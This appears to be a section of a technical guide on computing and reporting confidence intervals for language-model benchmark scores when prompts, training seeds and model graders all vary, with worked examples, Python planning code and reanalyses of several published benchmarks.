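The percentile bootstrap doesn't help with so few graders. With three graders, 1 in 27 resamples consists entirely of the strictest grader and 1 in 27 of the most lenient. Both shares exceed 2.5%, so when graders are the only source of variance, the 95% interval runs from the lowest grader's score to the highest. If each grader is equally likely to score above or below the true score, all three fall on the same side in a quarter of evaluations, and the interval misses the true score. Coverage is therefore 75% with three graders and 50% with two.

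Resampling prompts and graders together in the running example gives a variance of $4.0+\tfrac{2}{3}\times2.25=5.5$ squared points and an interval of plus or minus 4.6 points. Multiplying the grader part by $g/(g-1)$ corrects the variance, but the multiplier on the standard error, about 1.96, is still too small.

Using t ratios from the resamples can make the intervals very long. With three graders, one resample in nine contains the same grader three times, so it shows no disagreement between graders and its standard error is much too small. In Wang and Liu's simulations with two samples of three, this version of the bootstrap produced intervals that were on average more than 30 times as long as Hsu's. Its coverage can also be low when there are few prompts. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, it was only 60% for pass-or-fail scores on 15 prompts.

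### Choosing a method

The table below compares the methods for three graders. The last column assumes that there are many prompts and that graders account for three quarters of the true variance, which is a difficult case for Satterthwaite.

| Method | Half-width in the running example (points) | Coverage in the difficult case |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling prompts and graders | 4.6 | 86% |
| Parametric bootstrap of the t ratio | 5.2 | 92% |
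| Satterthwaite | 5.3 | 93% |
| Generalized interval | 7.4 | 97% |
| Separate multipliers | 7.6 | 97% |
| Smallest degrees of freedom | 10.8 | over 99% |

Separate multipliers are the best default when coverage must not fall below 95%. They need no simulation, and they guarantee that coverage for any mixture of variances as long as the effects are normally distributed. Satterthwaite is better when earlier evaluations show that graders or seeds contribute only a modest share of the variance.

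With two graders and no earlier data, an evaluator usually does better to treat the graders as fixed and report each grader's score separately, for example 70% from one and 74% from the other, each with an interval based on the prompts. The same applies to larger panels whose members disagree so strongly that their average has no clear meaning. Two training seeds are also usually better treated as fixed, which limits the claim to the two trained models.

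| Seeds or graders | Recommended method | When to treat them as fixed and show each score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A prior from comparable evaluations, or Satterthwaite if those evaluations put the source's share of the variance at a quarter or less | In most other cases |
| 3 | Satterthwaite if comparable evaluations put the share at half or less, otherwise separate multipliers or a generalized interval | If the resulting interval is too wide to be useful, or the scores conflict |
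| 4 or 5 | Satterthwaite, or separate multipliers if coverage must be at least 95% | If the claim concerns a named panel or particular trained models, or the scores conflict |

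## How many prompts, seeds and graders to use

An evaluator who is still planning can choose a design that depends less on two or three graders or seeds. Extra marks help most when they are used to sample more of the source that keeps the interval wide. That source is usually the prompts when the benchmark has an answer key, and often the graders when a few models mark the answers.

### Measured sizes of the sources

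MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with an answer key, so its scores have no grader variance. Messing analyzed 200 of its questions with four wordings and three models. Differences between questions accounted for 80% of the variance of the average score, and all the terms involving wordings accounted for only 2.7%. On the safety benchmark, differences in the graders' strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and differences between answers in the same hazard category accounted for 20.8%. About 94% of those answers were safe, and the graders disagreed mostly about the rest. The terms involving graders still made up 68% to 83% of the variance after Messing removed any one grader, so no single grader was responsible for their large share.

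In a much larger study, *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) also found that the choice of grader affects marks more than the grader's instructions do. Four open-weight models gave more than a million marks to texts in 27 languages. The researchers tried nine strategies for instructing these graders, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or translating the instructions. The choice of grader explained 8.7% of the variance between individual marks, and the strategy explained 1.2%. For summaries, the figures were 44% and 6%. The effect of a strategy also depended on the grader. Translated instructions raised one grader's average mark by 0.83 points on a five-point scale and lowered another's by 0.32.

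Even 8.7% of the variance between individual marks is a lot, because averaging over prompts does not shrink the grader part. But many of the texts were human-written reference answers, whose quality probably varied less than that of model answers, which would raise the graders' share. For translation, where most of the texts were machine output, the choice of grader explained only 0.6% of the variance.

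When Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, generations usually added more noise than the choice of prompts. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from prompts was typically less than half of the standard error from generations. For two training runs that started from the same model, tested on 500 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from prompts was about a sixth of that from generations. Which source is larger depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of understanding code, most of the noise came from prompts at a temperature of 0.2 and from generations at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. Both kinds of noise are independent across prompts, so a few hundred prompts are enough to estimate them well.

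The effect of the training seed on scores differs widely between studies. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three training runs of a model that learned to reason in Greek scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. That is a range of 7.7 points, compared with a margin of 3.4 points from sampling 1,000 prompts. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, found a range of only 0.7 points, with three runs scoring 76.4%, 75.7% and 75.8% on 83 competition problems. The improvement over the untrained model was 10.5 points, with an interval from 5.8 to 15.6 that reflected only the choice of prompts. Their scores may have varied less because training lasted only about a dozen steps. The benchmark also matters. When Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed, significant differences were more common than chance would produce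 on one benchmark and less common on another.

Prompt wording contributes little on MMLU but can matter a lot for open-ended tasks. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, using ten wordings and generating 100 responses per wording from each model. Wording explained 36% of the variance in originality but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas. Some of the wordings were deliberate strategies, such as giving the model a creative persona, so paraphrases would probably matter less. A model's average originality across the ten wordings has about 9 degrees of freedom, even though it is computed from 1,000 generations.

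The exposure to few degrees of freedom therefore depends on the kind of evaluation:

| Evaluation | Source with few levels | What to add first |
|---|---|---|
| One released model, marked with an answer key or software tests | Usually none | Prompts, or generations if prompts are scarce |
| One released model, marked by two to five graders | Graders | Graders |
| A training method, represented by two to five runs | Seeds | Training runs, unless earlier runs agreed closely |
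| Performance under many possible instructions, with a few tried | Wordings | Wordings |

### Planning with the half-width

The variance formula predicts the standard error of any proposed design. But the interval's width also depends on the multiplier, so an evaluator should compare designs by their half-widths.

In the worked example with 200 prompts, three seeds and three graders, the confidence interval had a half-width of 6.3 points. With marks from 0 to 1, the variance components calculated from its mean squares are: 0.06 for prompts, 0.0001 for seeds, 0.0009 for graders, 0.05 for the prompt-seed interaction, 0.02 for the prompt-grader interaction, zero for the seed-grader interaction, and 0.02 for the residual. The standard deviation is therefore 3 points between graders and 1 point between seeds.

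To plan a new design, the evaluator first uses these components to calculate the expected mean squares for the new numbers of prompts, seeds and graders. The formulas for $\hat V$ and $\nu$ then apply as before. In Python:

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import t

def planned_half_width(n, k, g, v):      # v holds variance components
    ps, pg, sg, e = g*v["ps"], k*v["pg"], n*v["sg"], v["e"]
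    ms = np.array([k*g*v["p"] + ps + pg + e,
                   n*g*v["s"] + ps + sg + e,
                   n*k*v["g"] + pg + sg + e,
                   ps + e, pg + e, sg + e, e])
    df = np.array([n-1, k-1, g-1, (n-1)*(k-1), (n-1)*(g-1),
                   (k-1)*(g-1), (n-1)*(k-1)*(g-1)])
    total = (np.array([1, 1, 1, -1, -1, -1, 1]) * ms).sum()
    nu = total**2 / (ms**2 / df).sum()
    return nu, t.ppf(0.975, nu) * np.sqrt(total / (n*k*g))

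v = dict(p=0.06, s=0.0001, g=0.0009, ps=0.05, pg=0.02, sg=0, e=0.02)
planned_half_width(200, 3, 10, v)        # about 29 and 0.047
```

| Prompts | Seeds | Graders | Marks | Standard error (points) | $\nu$ | Half-width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 3 | 1,800 | 2.76 | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| 400 | 3 | 3 | 3,600 | 2.34 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3 | 9,000 | 2.05 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| 200 | 10 | 3 | 6,000 | 2.59 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
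| 150 | 3 | 4 | 1,800 | 2.85 | 17 | 6.0 |
| 200 | 3 | 5 | 3,000 | 2.50 | 20 | 5.2 |
| 200 | 3 | 10 | 6,000 | 2.28 | 29 | 4.7 |
| 400 | 3 | 10 | 12,000 | 1.79 | 25 | 3.7 |

Doubling the number of prompts reduces the standard error by 15% but the half-width by only 7%, because $\nu$ falls and the multiplier rises. With 1,000 prompts the interval is slightly wider than with 400. Adding two graders narrows the interval more than adding 200 prompts and requires fewer marks. It also requires no new answers, because the extra graders can mark the existing ones.

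Comparing designs by standard error alone can mislead. The design with 150 prompts and four graders uses the same 1,800 marks as the original and has a larger standard error, but its interval is narrower because $\nu$ doubles.

Once there are ten graders, adding prompts becomes worthwhile again, and doubling them cuts the half-width from 4.7 to 3.7 points. Seven extra training runs would narrow the original interval by only 0.3 points, because scores vary so little between seeds in this example.

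The same calculation applies to Messing's safety data if the three graders are treated as a sample of graders in general. Doubling the number of answers would reduce the standard error by about 10% but the interval's width by only about 2%. Doubling the graders to six would reduce the standard error by about 20% and the interval's width by about 40%. Messing's projections use 1.96 throughout, so they leave out the smaller multiplier that comes with more graders. Even so, they show more benefit from adding graders than from repetition. Moving from one wording and one grader to three of each cut the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Moving to five wordings and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

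A planned half-width is a typical value, and the reported one may differ. With three graders in the example, the middle 80% of evaluations would report half-widths between 4.4 and 9.2 points, depending on how much the graders happened to agree. Adding graders makes the half-width smaller and more predictable. With ten, the range is 4.4 to 4.9 points.

### Getting the inputs from a pilot

A pilot is a small version of the evaluation in which every grader marks every answer. The evaluator estimates the variance components from the pilot's mean squares or with a mixed model, then uses them to try out designs as above. Messing recommends including a broad set of plausible graders, because a pilot cannot reveal disagreement with graders it leaves out.

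The difficulty is that a pilot with few graders gives a very rough estimate of how much graders vary. In Kishore's simulated data, the estimated variance between three graders was 0.077 squared points on a scale from 0 to 5, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. In standard deviations, the estimate was 0.28 points and the interval ran from 0.14 to 2.0. The chi-square distribution gives the approximate range for any number of graders or seeds:

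| Seeds or graders in the pilot | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 |

The consequences for planning can be severe. In the Greek study, the standard deviation between training runs was 4.4 points, with an interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Its formula for the number of runs needed to detect a difference $\Delta$ between two training methods, with 90% probability, is

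$$k\approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2\quad\text{runs of each method.}$$

For a difference of 6.3 points and $\sigma=4.4$, this gives about 11 runs. It gives 3 runs at the lower end of the interval for $\sigma$ and about 400 at the upper end. The interval also assumes a normal distribution, which is doubtful here, since two runs scored about 76% and the third fell well below them.

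A rough estimate can still be enough when the source of variance is small. In Gkountouras and colleagues' three runs on 83 problems, the sample standard deviation was about 0.4 points. Even at 6.3 times that value, seeds would add only about 1.4 points to the standard error of a three-run average, while the choice of prompts contributed about 2.5 points to the standard error of the improvement.

When a source of variance is large, the evaluator should check that the planned interval would still be narrow enough if the pilot underestimated that variance, for example because its graders happened to agree. In the worked example, doubling the standard deviation between graders from 3 to 6 points would widen the planned interval from ±6.3 to ±12 with three graders, but only from ±4.7 to ±5.8 with ten. Using ten graders is therefore safer if the pilot had only three.

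Using more graders and fewer prompts in the pilot also makes the estimate of grader variance more precise. Suppose the budget is 600 marks on answers from one of the trained models in the example. The estimate's standard deviation is 122% of the true value with 200 prompts and three graders, but 82% with 60 prompts and ten graders. Cutting the prompts much further would make the estimate less precise, because disagreements about particular prompts would obscure the differences in graders' strictness. Wordings are easy to add, and Kishore suggests using six to ten.

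Seeds are harder to pilot because each one requires a training run. Runs from earlier projects with a similar model and method are often the only practical source, and pooling several such projects gives more degrees of freedom than three new runs.

Generation noise is much easier to measure. Wang simulated 100 pass-or-fail prompts with five generations each. Averaging the within-prompt variances gave a noise estimate with about 500 times less variance than one based on the spread of the five run scores. The average draws on all 100 prompts, while the spread of the run scores has only 4 degrees of freedom. Averaging within-prompt variances does not work for training seeds, because their effects are shared across prompts.

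A rough pilot is a more reliable guide to what to add than to how much. In Messing's main simulation, the projections identified the most useful change to the design in every repetition. If the budget allows, the evaluator can therefore start by adding a few levels to the largest source of variance in the pilot, then recalculate the half-width. The decision to stop should not depend on whether the latest graders happen to agree, because that would favor intervals that are too narrow.

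### Comparing two models on the same prompts and graders

Many evaluations ask which of two models is better, not how well one model does. If both models answer the same prompts and the same graders mark both, the evaluator should subtract the marks first. For prompt $i$ and grader $j$, let

$$d_{ij}=x^A_{ij}-x^B_{ij}.$$

All the formulas for prompts crossed with graders then apply with $d_{ij}$ in place of $x_{ij}$. Grader strictness and prompt difficulty cancel when they affect both models equally. The advantage of one model over the other still varies across prompts and graders.

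Suppose model A is the model that scored 72% on 500 prompts, and model B scores 68%. The three graders' average marks are:

| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 69.4 | 72.0 | 74.6 | 72.0 |
| Model B | 66.4 | 68.0 | 69.6 | 68.0 |
| Difference | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Wang found that the standard error of a paired difference is often close to that of a single model's score. The prompts give a single score a standard error of 2.0 points here, so we use 2.0 for the difference too. The three grader differences have a standard deviation of 1.0, which adds a standard error of 0.58. The simple sum gives a combined standard error of 2.08 points with about 214 degrees of freedom, so the difference is 4.0 points plus or minus 4.1. Treating the two scores as independent would give plus or minus 6.8, because it would count the strictness each grader applies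 to both models as noise.

Suppose Grader 1 strongly prefers model A, and the three differences are 9.0, 1.5 and 1.5. The average is still 4.0, but the graders' standard error rises to 2.5 points. With 5.4 degrees of freedom, the interval is 4.0 plus or minus 8.1 points. Adding prompts would not remove the graders' part of this uncertainty.

Anand measured such preferences with nine model graders and 42 systems, each a combination of a model and an instruction. On MT-Bench, the smallest difference detectable with one grader was 0.63 points on a scale from 0 to 5 with 30 prompts, and still 0.54 with 80. Anand also found 17 improvements on MT-Bench in published papers, with a median of 0.17 points, and all were below the detection threshold. The threshold might be lower with better graders, since the nine included a deliberately weak one. But resampling only the prompts gave intervals too narrow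 by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8 across four sets of prompts.

Anand also calculated the best way to divide a fixed number of marks per system on MT-Bench. The best design was 30 prompts and four graders for 120 marks, 60 prompts and six graders for 360, and 108 prompts and ten graders for 1,080. Marking each answer once was best at every budget. These designs minimize the standard error, so including the multiplier would favor graders even more at the smallest budget.

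Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, warn that models used as graders may favor their own output and so distort comparisons. An evaluator comparing models from two developers should therefore avoid a grader panel made up mostly of one developer's models. Removing graders that favor their own output solves only part of the problem, because in Anand's data this self-preference explained less than 5% of the variance from graders ranking systems differently.

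Asking graders which of two answers is better can reduce their disagreement. When Anand did this with four graders, the variance from their preferences was about 1% of the variance between systems, compared with two thirds when nine graders scored MT-Bench answers one at a time. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Every grader should therefore see each pair in both orders, and the evaluator should average the two results before calculating the interval.

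Extra generations are more useful in paired comparisons than for single scores, because pairing removes much of the variation between prompts but leaves the generation noise. Wang illustrates this with models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. A difference between two models must be about 11 points to be significant if the evaluator treats their scores as independent, and about 8 points with pairing. If the evaluator also averages over many generations, the threshold falls to between 2 and 4 points.

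Pairing does not cancel training seeds, because each method has its own trained models. With $k_A$ runs of method A and $k_B$ runs of method B, a simple variance estimate for the difference in scores is

$$\hat V=\frac{s_p^2}{n}+\frac{s_g^2}{g}+\frac{s_A^2}{k_A}+\frac{s_B^2}{k_B}.$$

Here $s_p^2$ is the variance of the $n$ prompt-level differences, $s_g^2$ is the variance of the $g$ grader-level differences, and $s_A^2$ and $s_B^2$ are the variances of the run scores for methods A and B. In the Satterthwaite formula, the four terms have $n-1$, $g-1$, $k_A-1$ and $k_B-1$ degrees of freedom. If each method had three runs with the Greek study's standard deviation of 4.4 points, seed variance alone would give an interval of plus or minus 10 points.

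The half-width also needs to be well below the difference the evaluator hopes to find. If the true difference equals the half-width, the interval excludes zero about half the time. For a 90% chance of excluding zero, the half-width should be no more than about 60% of the true difference, which is 2.4 points for a difference of 4 points.

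## Reporting the interval and checking a published one

If prompts, seeds and graders are all crossed, anyone can recompute a Satterthwaite interval from eleven numbers: the score, the numbers of prompts, seeds and graders, and the seven mean squares. A report should also print the standard error, degrees of freedom and multiplier, so that readers can spot mistakes such as counting rows. For the worked example with 200 prompts, the list looks like this:

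| What to state | Worked example |
|---|---|
| Claim | How this training method scores on prompts of this kind, as judged by competent graders |
| Random and fixed sources | Prompts, seeds and graders all random |
| Design | 200 prompts, 3 training seeds, 3 graders, fully crossed, one generation per prompt and seed, no missing marks |
| Mean squares | Prompts 0.77, seeds 0.23, graders 0.62, prompt × seed 0.17, prompt × grader 0.08, seed × grader 0.02, residual 0.02 |
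| Standard error | 2.76 points, from the formula with subtractions |
| Degrees of freedom and multiplier | 8.5 and 2.28 |
| Average for each seed | 66.1%, 67.9%, 70.0% |
| Average for each grader | 65.0%, 67.6%, 71.4% |

One sentence in the main text can hold most of this:

> The training method scores 68.0%, with a 95% Satterthwaite interval of 61.7% to 74.3% (standard error 2.76 points, 8.5 degrees of freedom, multiplier 2.28). The score is based on 200 prompts, three training seeds and three graders, all crossed and all treated as random.

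The mean squares can go in an appendix so that readers can recalculate the interval for a different claim. Someone who accepts these three graders as the standard but wants to generalize to new prompts and seeds needs only three of the mean squares. The variance is then $(0.77+0.23-0.17)/1800$, which gives a standard error of 2.1 points. With 23 degrees of freedom, the interval is plus or minus 4.4 points instead of 6.3.

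Variance components are less useful because small ones can round to zero. The grader component in the example is 0.0009, so a table with two decimals would show it as 0.00, even though graders cause most of the uncertainty about the degrees of freedom. A reader also cannot recover a mean square from a component that the software has set to zero.

If the interval leaves out a source of variance, the report should say so, as *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* does for training seeds.

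The report should also list the settings that stayed the same throughout the evaluation, because they can shift the score without adding visible variance. Engineers at Anthropic gave AI agents up to five times the usual memory on 227 software problems from SWE-bench, and the scores rose by 1.54 points. For agents, the report should give the memory and time limits as well as the benchmark version, the instructions and the temperature.

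### What current reports include

The system cards that AI companies publish with new models often mention error bars when comparing scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a factual accuracy score as slightly below an earlier model's but "within error bars". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes slightly lower results on election integrity as "within the margin of error".

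If an interval is too narrow, a claim that a difference lies within it still holds, because the correct interval would be wider. But the wider interval would also allow for a larger decline, which matters when the score measures safety. If a difference lies outside the error bars, the reader needs to know which sources of variance they include.

Comparisons between companies are harder to check. Anthropic says in the card for Fable 5.1 that figures for other developers' models generally come from those developers' publications or public leaderboards. A reader who has only the published averages can't subtract the scores prompt by prompt, and the two evaluations may have used different settings.

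Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that separates out the variance due to wordings, temperatures or interactions. SWE-bench and Tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, report scores without any interval. MLE-bench and PaperBench, which test machine-learning engineering and the replication of research papers, report a standard error across repeated runs of the same tasks. The evaluation company Vals.ai also counts only variation between reruns. In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI resamples the attempts at each problem and acknowledges that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

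### L2-Bench: 999 degrees of freedom and one grader

*L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,000 language-teaching tasks, such as planning a lesson or giving feedback to a learner. Each model answered every task three times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the answers against pass-or-fail criteria. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 85.5%, with an interval from 84.9% to 86.2%.

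The method follows Miller's recommendations but uses Student's t with $N-1$, or 999, degrees of freedom. That is the right number for the tasks, and it gives a multiplier of 1.96 to two decimals. But the interval includes no uncertainty from the grader, as Edgell and colleagues state. Changing the degrees of freedom would not add that uncertainty, because there is only one grader.

They did compare the grader with another model, DeepSeek V3.2, on 326 criteria, and the two gave the same verdict on 92.3% of them. This agreement is weak evidence of how much the choice of grader affects the score, because that depends on whether the disagreements cancel out. With 7.7% disagreement, the difference between the two graders' pass rates has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the comparison could easily miss a 2-point difference in strictness. If the standard deviation between graders were just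 1 point, the half-width for Opus 4.7 would rise from 0.7 to 2.1 points.

For the ranking, the main concern is that the grader may be especially lenient toward the top-ranked model, since both belong to the Claude family. Edgell and colleagues caution that grader error and ambiguous criteria might account for the 1.4-point gap at the top.

Their formula also has a small error in the other direction. As they describe it, it adds the variance between runs to the variance of the task averages, which already includes it. The variance of the task averages is 85 to 92% of the sum, so the standard error is 4 to 8% too large.

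### Terminal-Bench 2.0: intervals from reruns

*Terminal-Bench* (2026) presents 89 command-line tasks for testing AI agents. An agent passes a task only if every check for that task succeeds. Each leaderboard entry is an average over five runs, according to *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a guide to running the test. The leaderboard's intervals reflect only how much each task's results vary between runs, so they apply to these 89 tasks and not to similar tasks in general.

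The size of the error depends on how much tasks differ. Let $\rho$ be the share of the variance of single pass-or-fail results that comes from differences between tasks, and let $m$ be the number of runs. An interval that treats the tasks as a sample is

$$\sqrt{1+\frac{m\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

times as wide as one from reruns alone. A LessWrong post, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, puts $\rho$ between 0.5 and 0.8 for agents on this leaderboard. With five runs, the interval from reruns is then too narrow by a factor of 2.4 to 4.6. Extra runs increase this factor, because they shrink the published interval much more than the correct one.

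The post also compares agents after resampling the tasks. Of the 25 pairs of adjacent agents on the leaderboard, 24 were statistically indistinguishable. Only 23% of all 325 possible pairs were indistinguishable, so the benchmark still separates strong agents from weak ones.

Messing reanalyzed 22,198 attempts by 17 models and added another source of variance, the harness, which is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and carries out its commands. The published intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models, while his wider intervals separate none.

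Messing's data include six harnesses, and he estimates that the interaction of model and harness has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If two models each run under one harness, the difference between their scores contains two such effects, which alone would give an interval of plus or minus 9.7 points. But the result for neighboring models probably doesn't depend on this term, because the LessWrong analysis reached nearly the same result by resampling tasks alone.

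Whether to treat the harness as a random factor is debatable. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of the benchmark, found that switching harnesses lowered an OpenAI model's accuracy by up to 29.9 points, but that a longer time limit for each task closed the gap. The harness effect in that comparison came from the time limit, which an evaluator can set and report.

The audit also found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. Corrections raised scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking of the 19 agents. Rerunning the defective tasks could not have revealed this error. Terminal-Bench has since reached version 4.0, which allows eight hours for every task. Its maintainers now raise the first digit of the version number whenever a change means that old results are no longer valid unless rerun, so a score should be reported with its version number.

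### A reader's check

A reader can often estimate how much wider a published interval should be:

1. **Which sources vary?** List what a second team would change when checking the claim, such as prompts, training seeds, graders or wordings. Compare this list with what the published interval includes.
2. **Which source has the fewest levels?** Count independent seeds or graders, not reruns.
3. **How much of the variance could it supply?** If the averages for its $k$ levels have standard deviation $s$, its part of the variance is $B=s^2/k$. A published half-width $h$ that covers only prompts gives $W=(h/1.96)^2$. The share is $B/(W+B)$.
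4. **How wide should the interval be?** Multiply the published half-width by the factor in the table.

| Share of variance from the missing source | 2 levels | 3 levels | 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

These factors account for both the missing variance and the Satterthwaite multiplier, and they assume many prompts. If the published standard error already includes the source's variance and only the multiplier is wrong, the correction is smaller. For a source with three levels that contributes half of the variance, it is 1.2 instead of 1.7.

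Some reports give only the lowest and highest of three scores. The standard deviation is then between 50% and 58% of the range, which is precise enough for this purpose. If there is only one grader or seed, the reader has to use a standard deviation from a comparable evaluation or treat the score as applying only to that grader or seed.

### The check on a published score

*MetroLLM-Bench* (Hendriks, 2026) tests language models as the software behind a public transport ticket machine. A small fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters averaged 81.2% on 238 cases over three training runs with different seeds, which scored 76.8%, 82.1% and 84.7%. The paper's bootstrap intervals account only for variation from the choice of cases, and Hendriks reports the variation between seeds separately.

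If the claim is about the training method, both cases and seeds vary. A program calculates this score without a model grader, so seeds are the source of variance with the fewest levels. The standard deviation across the three seeds is 4.0 points, so the standard error is $4.0/\sqrt{3} = 2.3$ points.

The paper gives no interval for this model's score, but the reader can put an upper limit on the standard error from the cases. Marks between 0 and 1 cannot vary more than pass-or-fail marks with the same average, so with 238 cases this standard error is at most about 2.5 points. For other models in the study, partial credit made the interval roughly half as wide as pass-or-fail marks would, which would make the standard error about 1.3 points here. The seeds therefore account for between 46% and 77% of the variance.

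An interval for the cases alone would be plus or minus 2.5 to 5.0 points. Multiplying 2.5 by the table's factor of 3.0 gives about 7.5, and multiplying 5.0 by the factor of 1.7 gives about 8.5. The full Satterthwaite calculation gives 8.0 and 7.7, so the corrected interval is about plus or minus 8 points whichever value is right for the cases. Because the seeds may supply more than half of the variance, a cautious reader would use separate multipliers, which give plus or minus 10 to 11 points.

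The paper's table also lists a "seed-spread" of ±3.97 points for this model. This is half the difference between the lowest and highest scores, but a reader could easily mistake it for a confidence interval. The t-interval from the three seeds alone is ±10 points.

This uncertainty also affects the measured benefit of fine-tuning. The original model scored 74.2%, so the average gain was 7.0 points, which is less than the 10-point half-width from the seeds. All three runs improved on the original model, but if fine-tuning had no effect, three runs would still all change in the same direction a quarter of the time. Fine-tuning also improved the models with 4 and 9 billion parameters with both seeds tried. That makes a real benefit more plausible, but its size for the smallest model is still uncertain.

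For someone who only wants to use the model, the seed is fixed, because the published version comes from the run that scored 76.8%. The relevant result is therefore 76.8% rather than the average of the three runs, with an interval of at most about plus or minus 5.4 points for the choice of cases.
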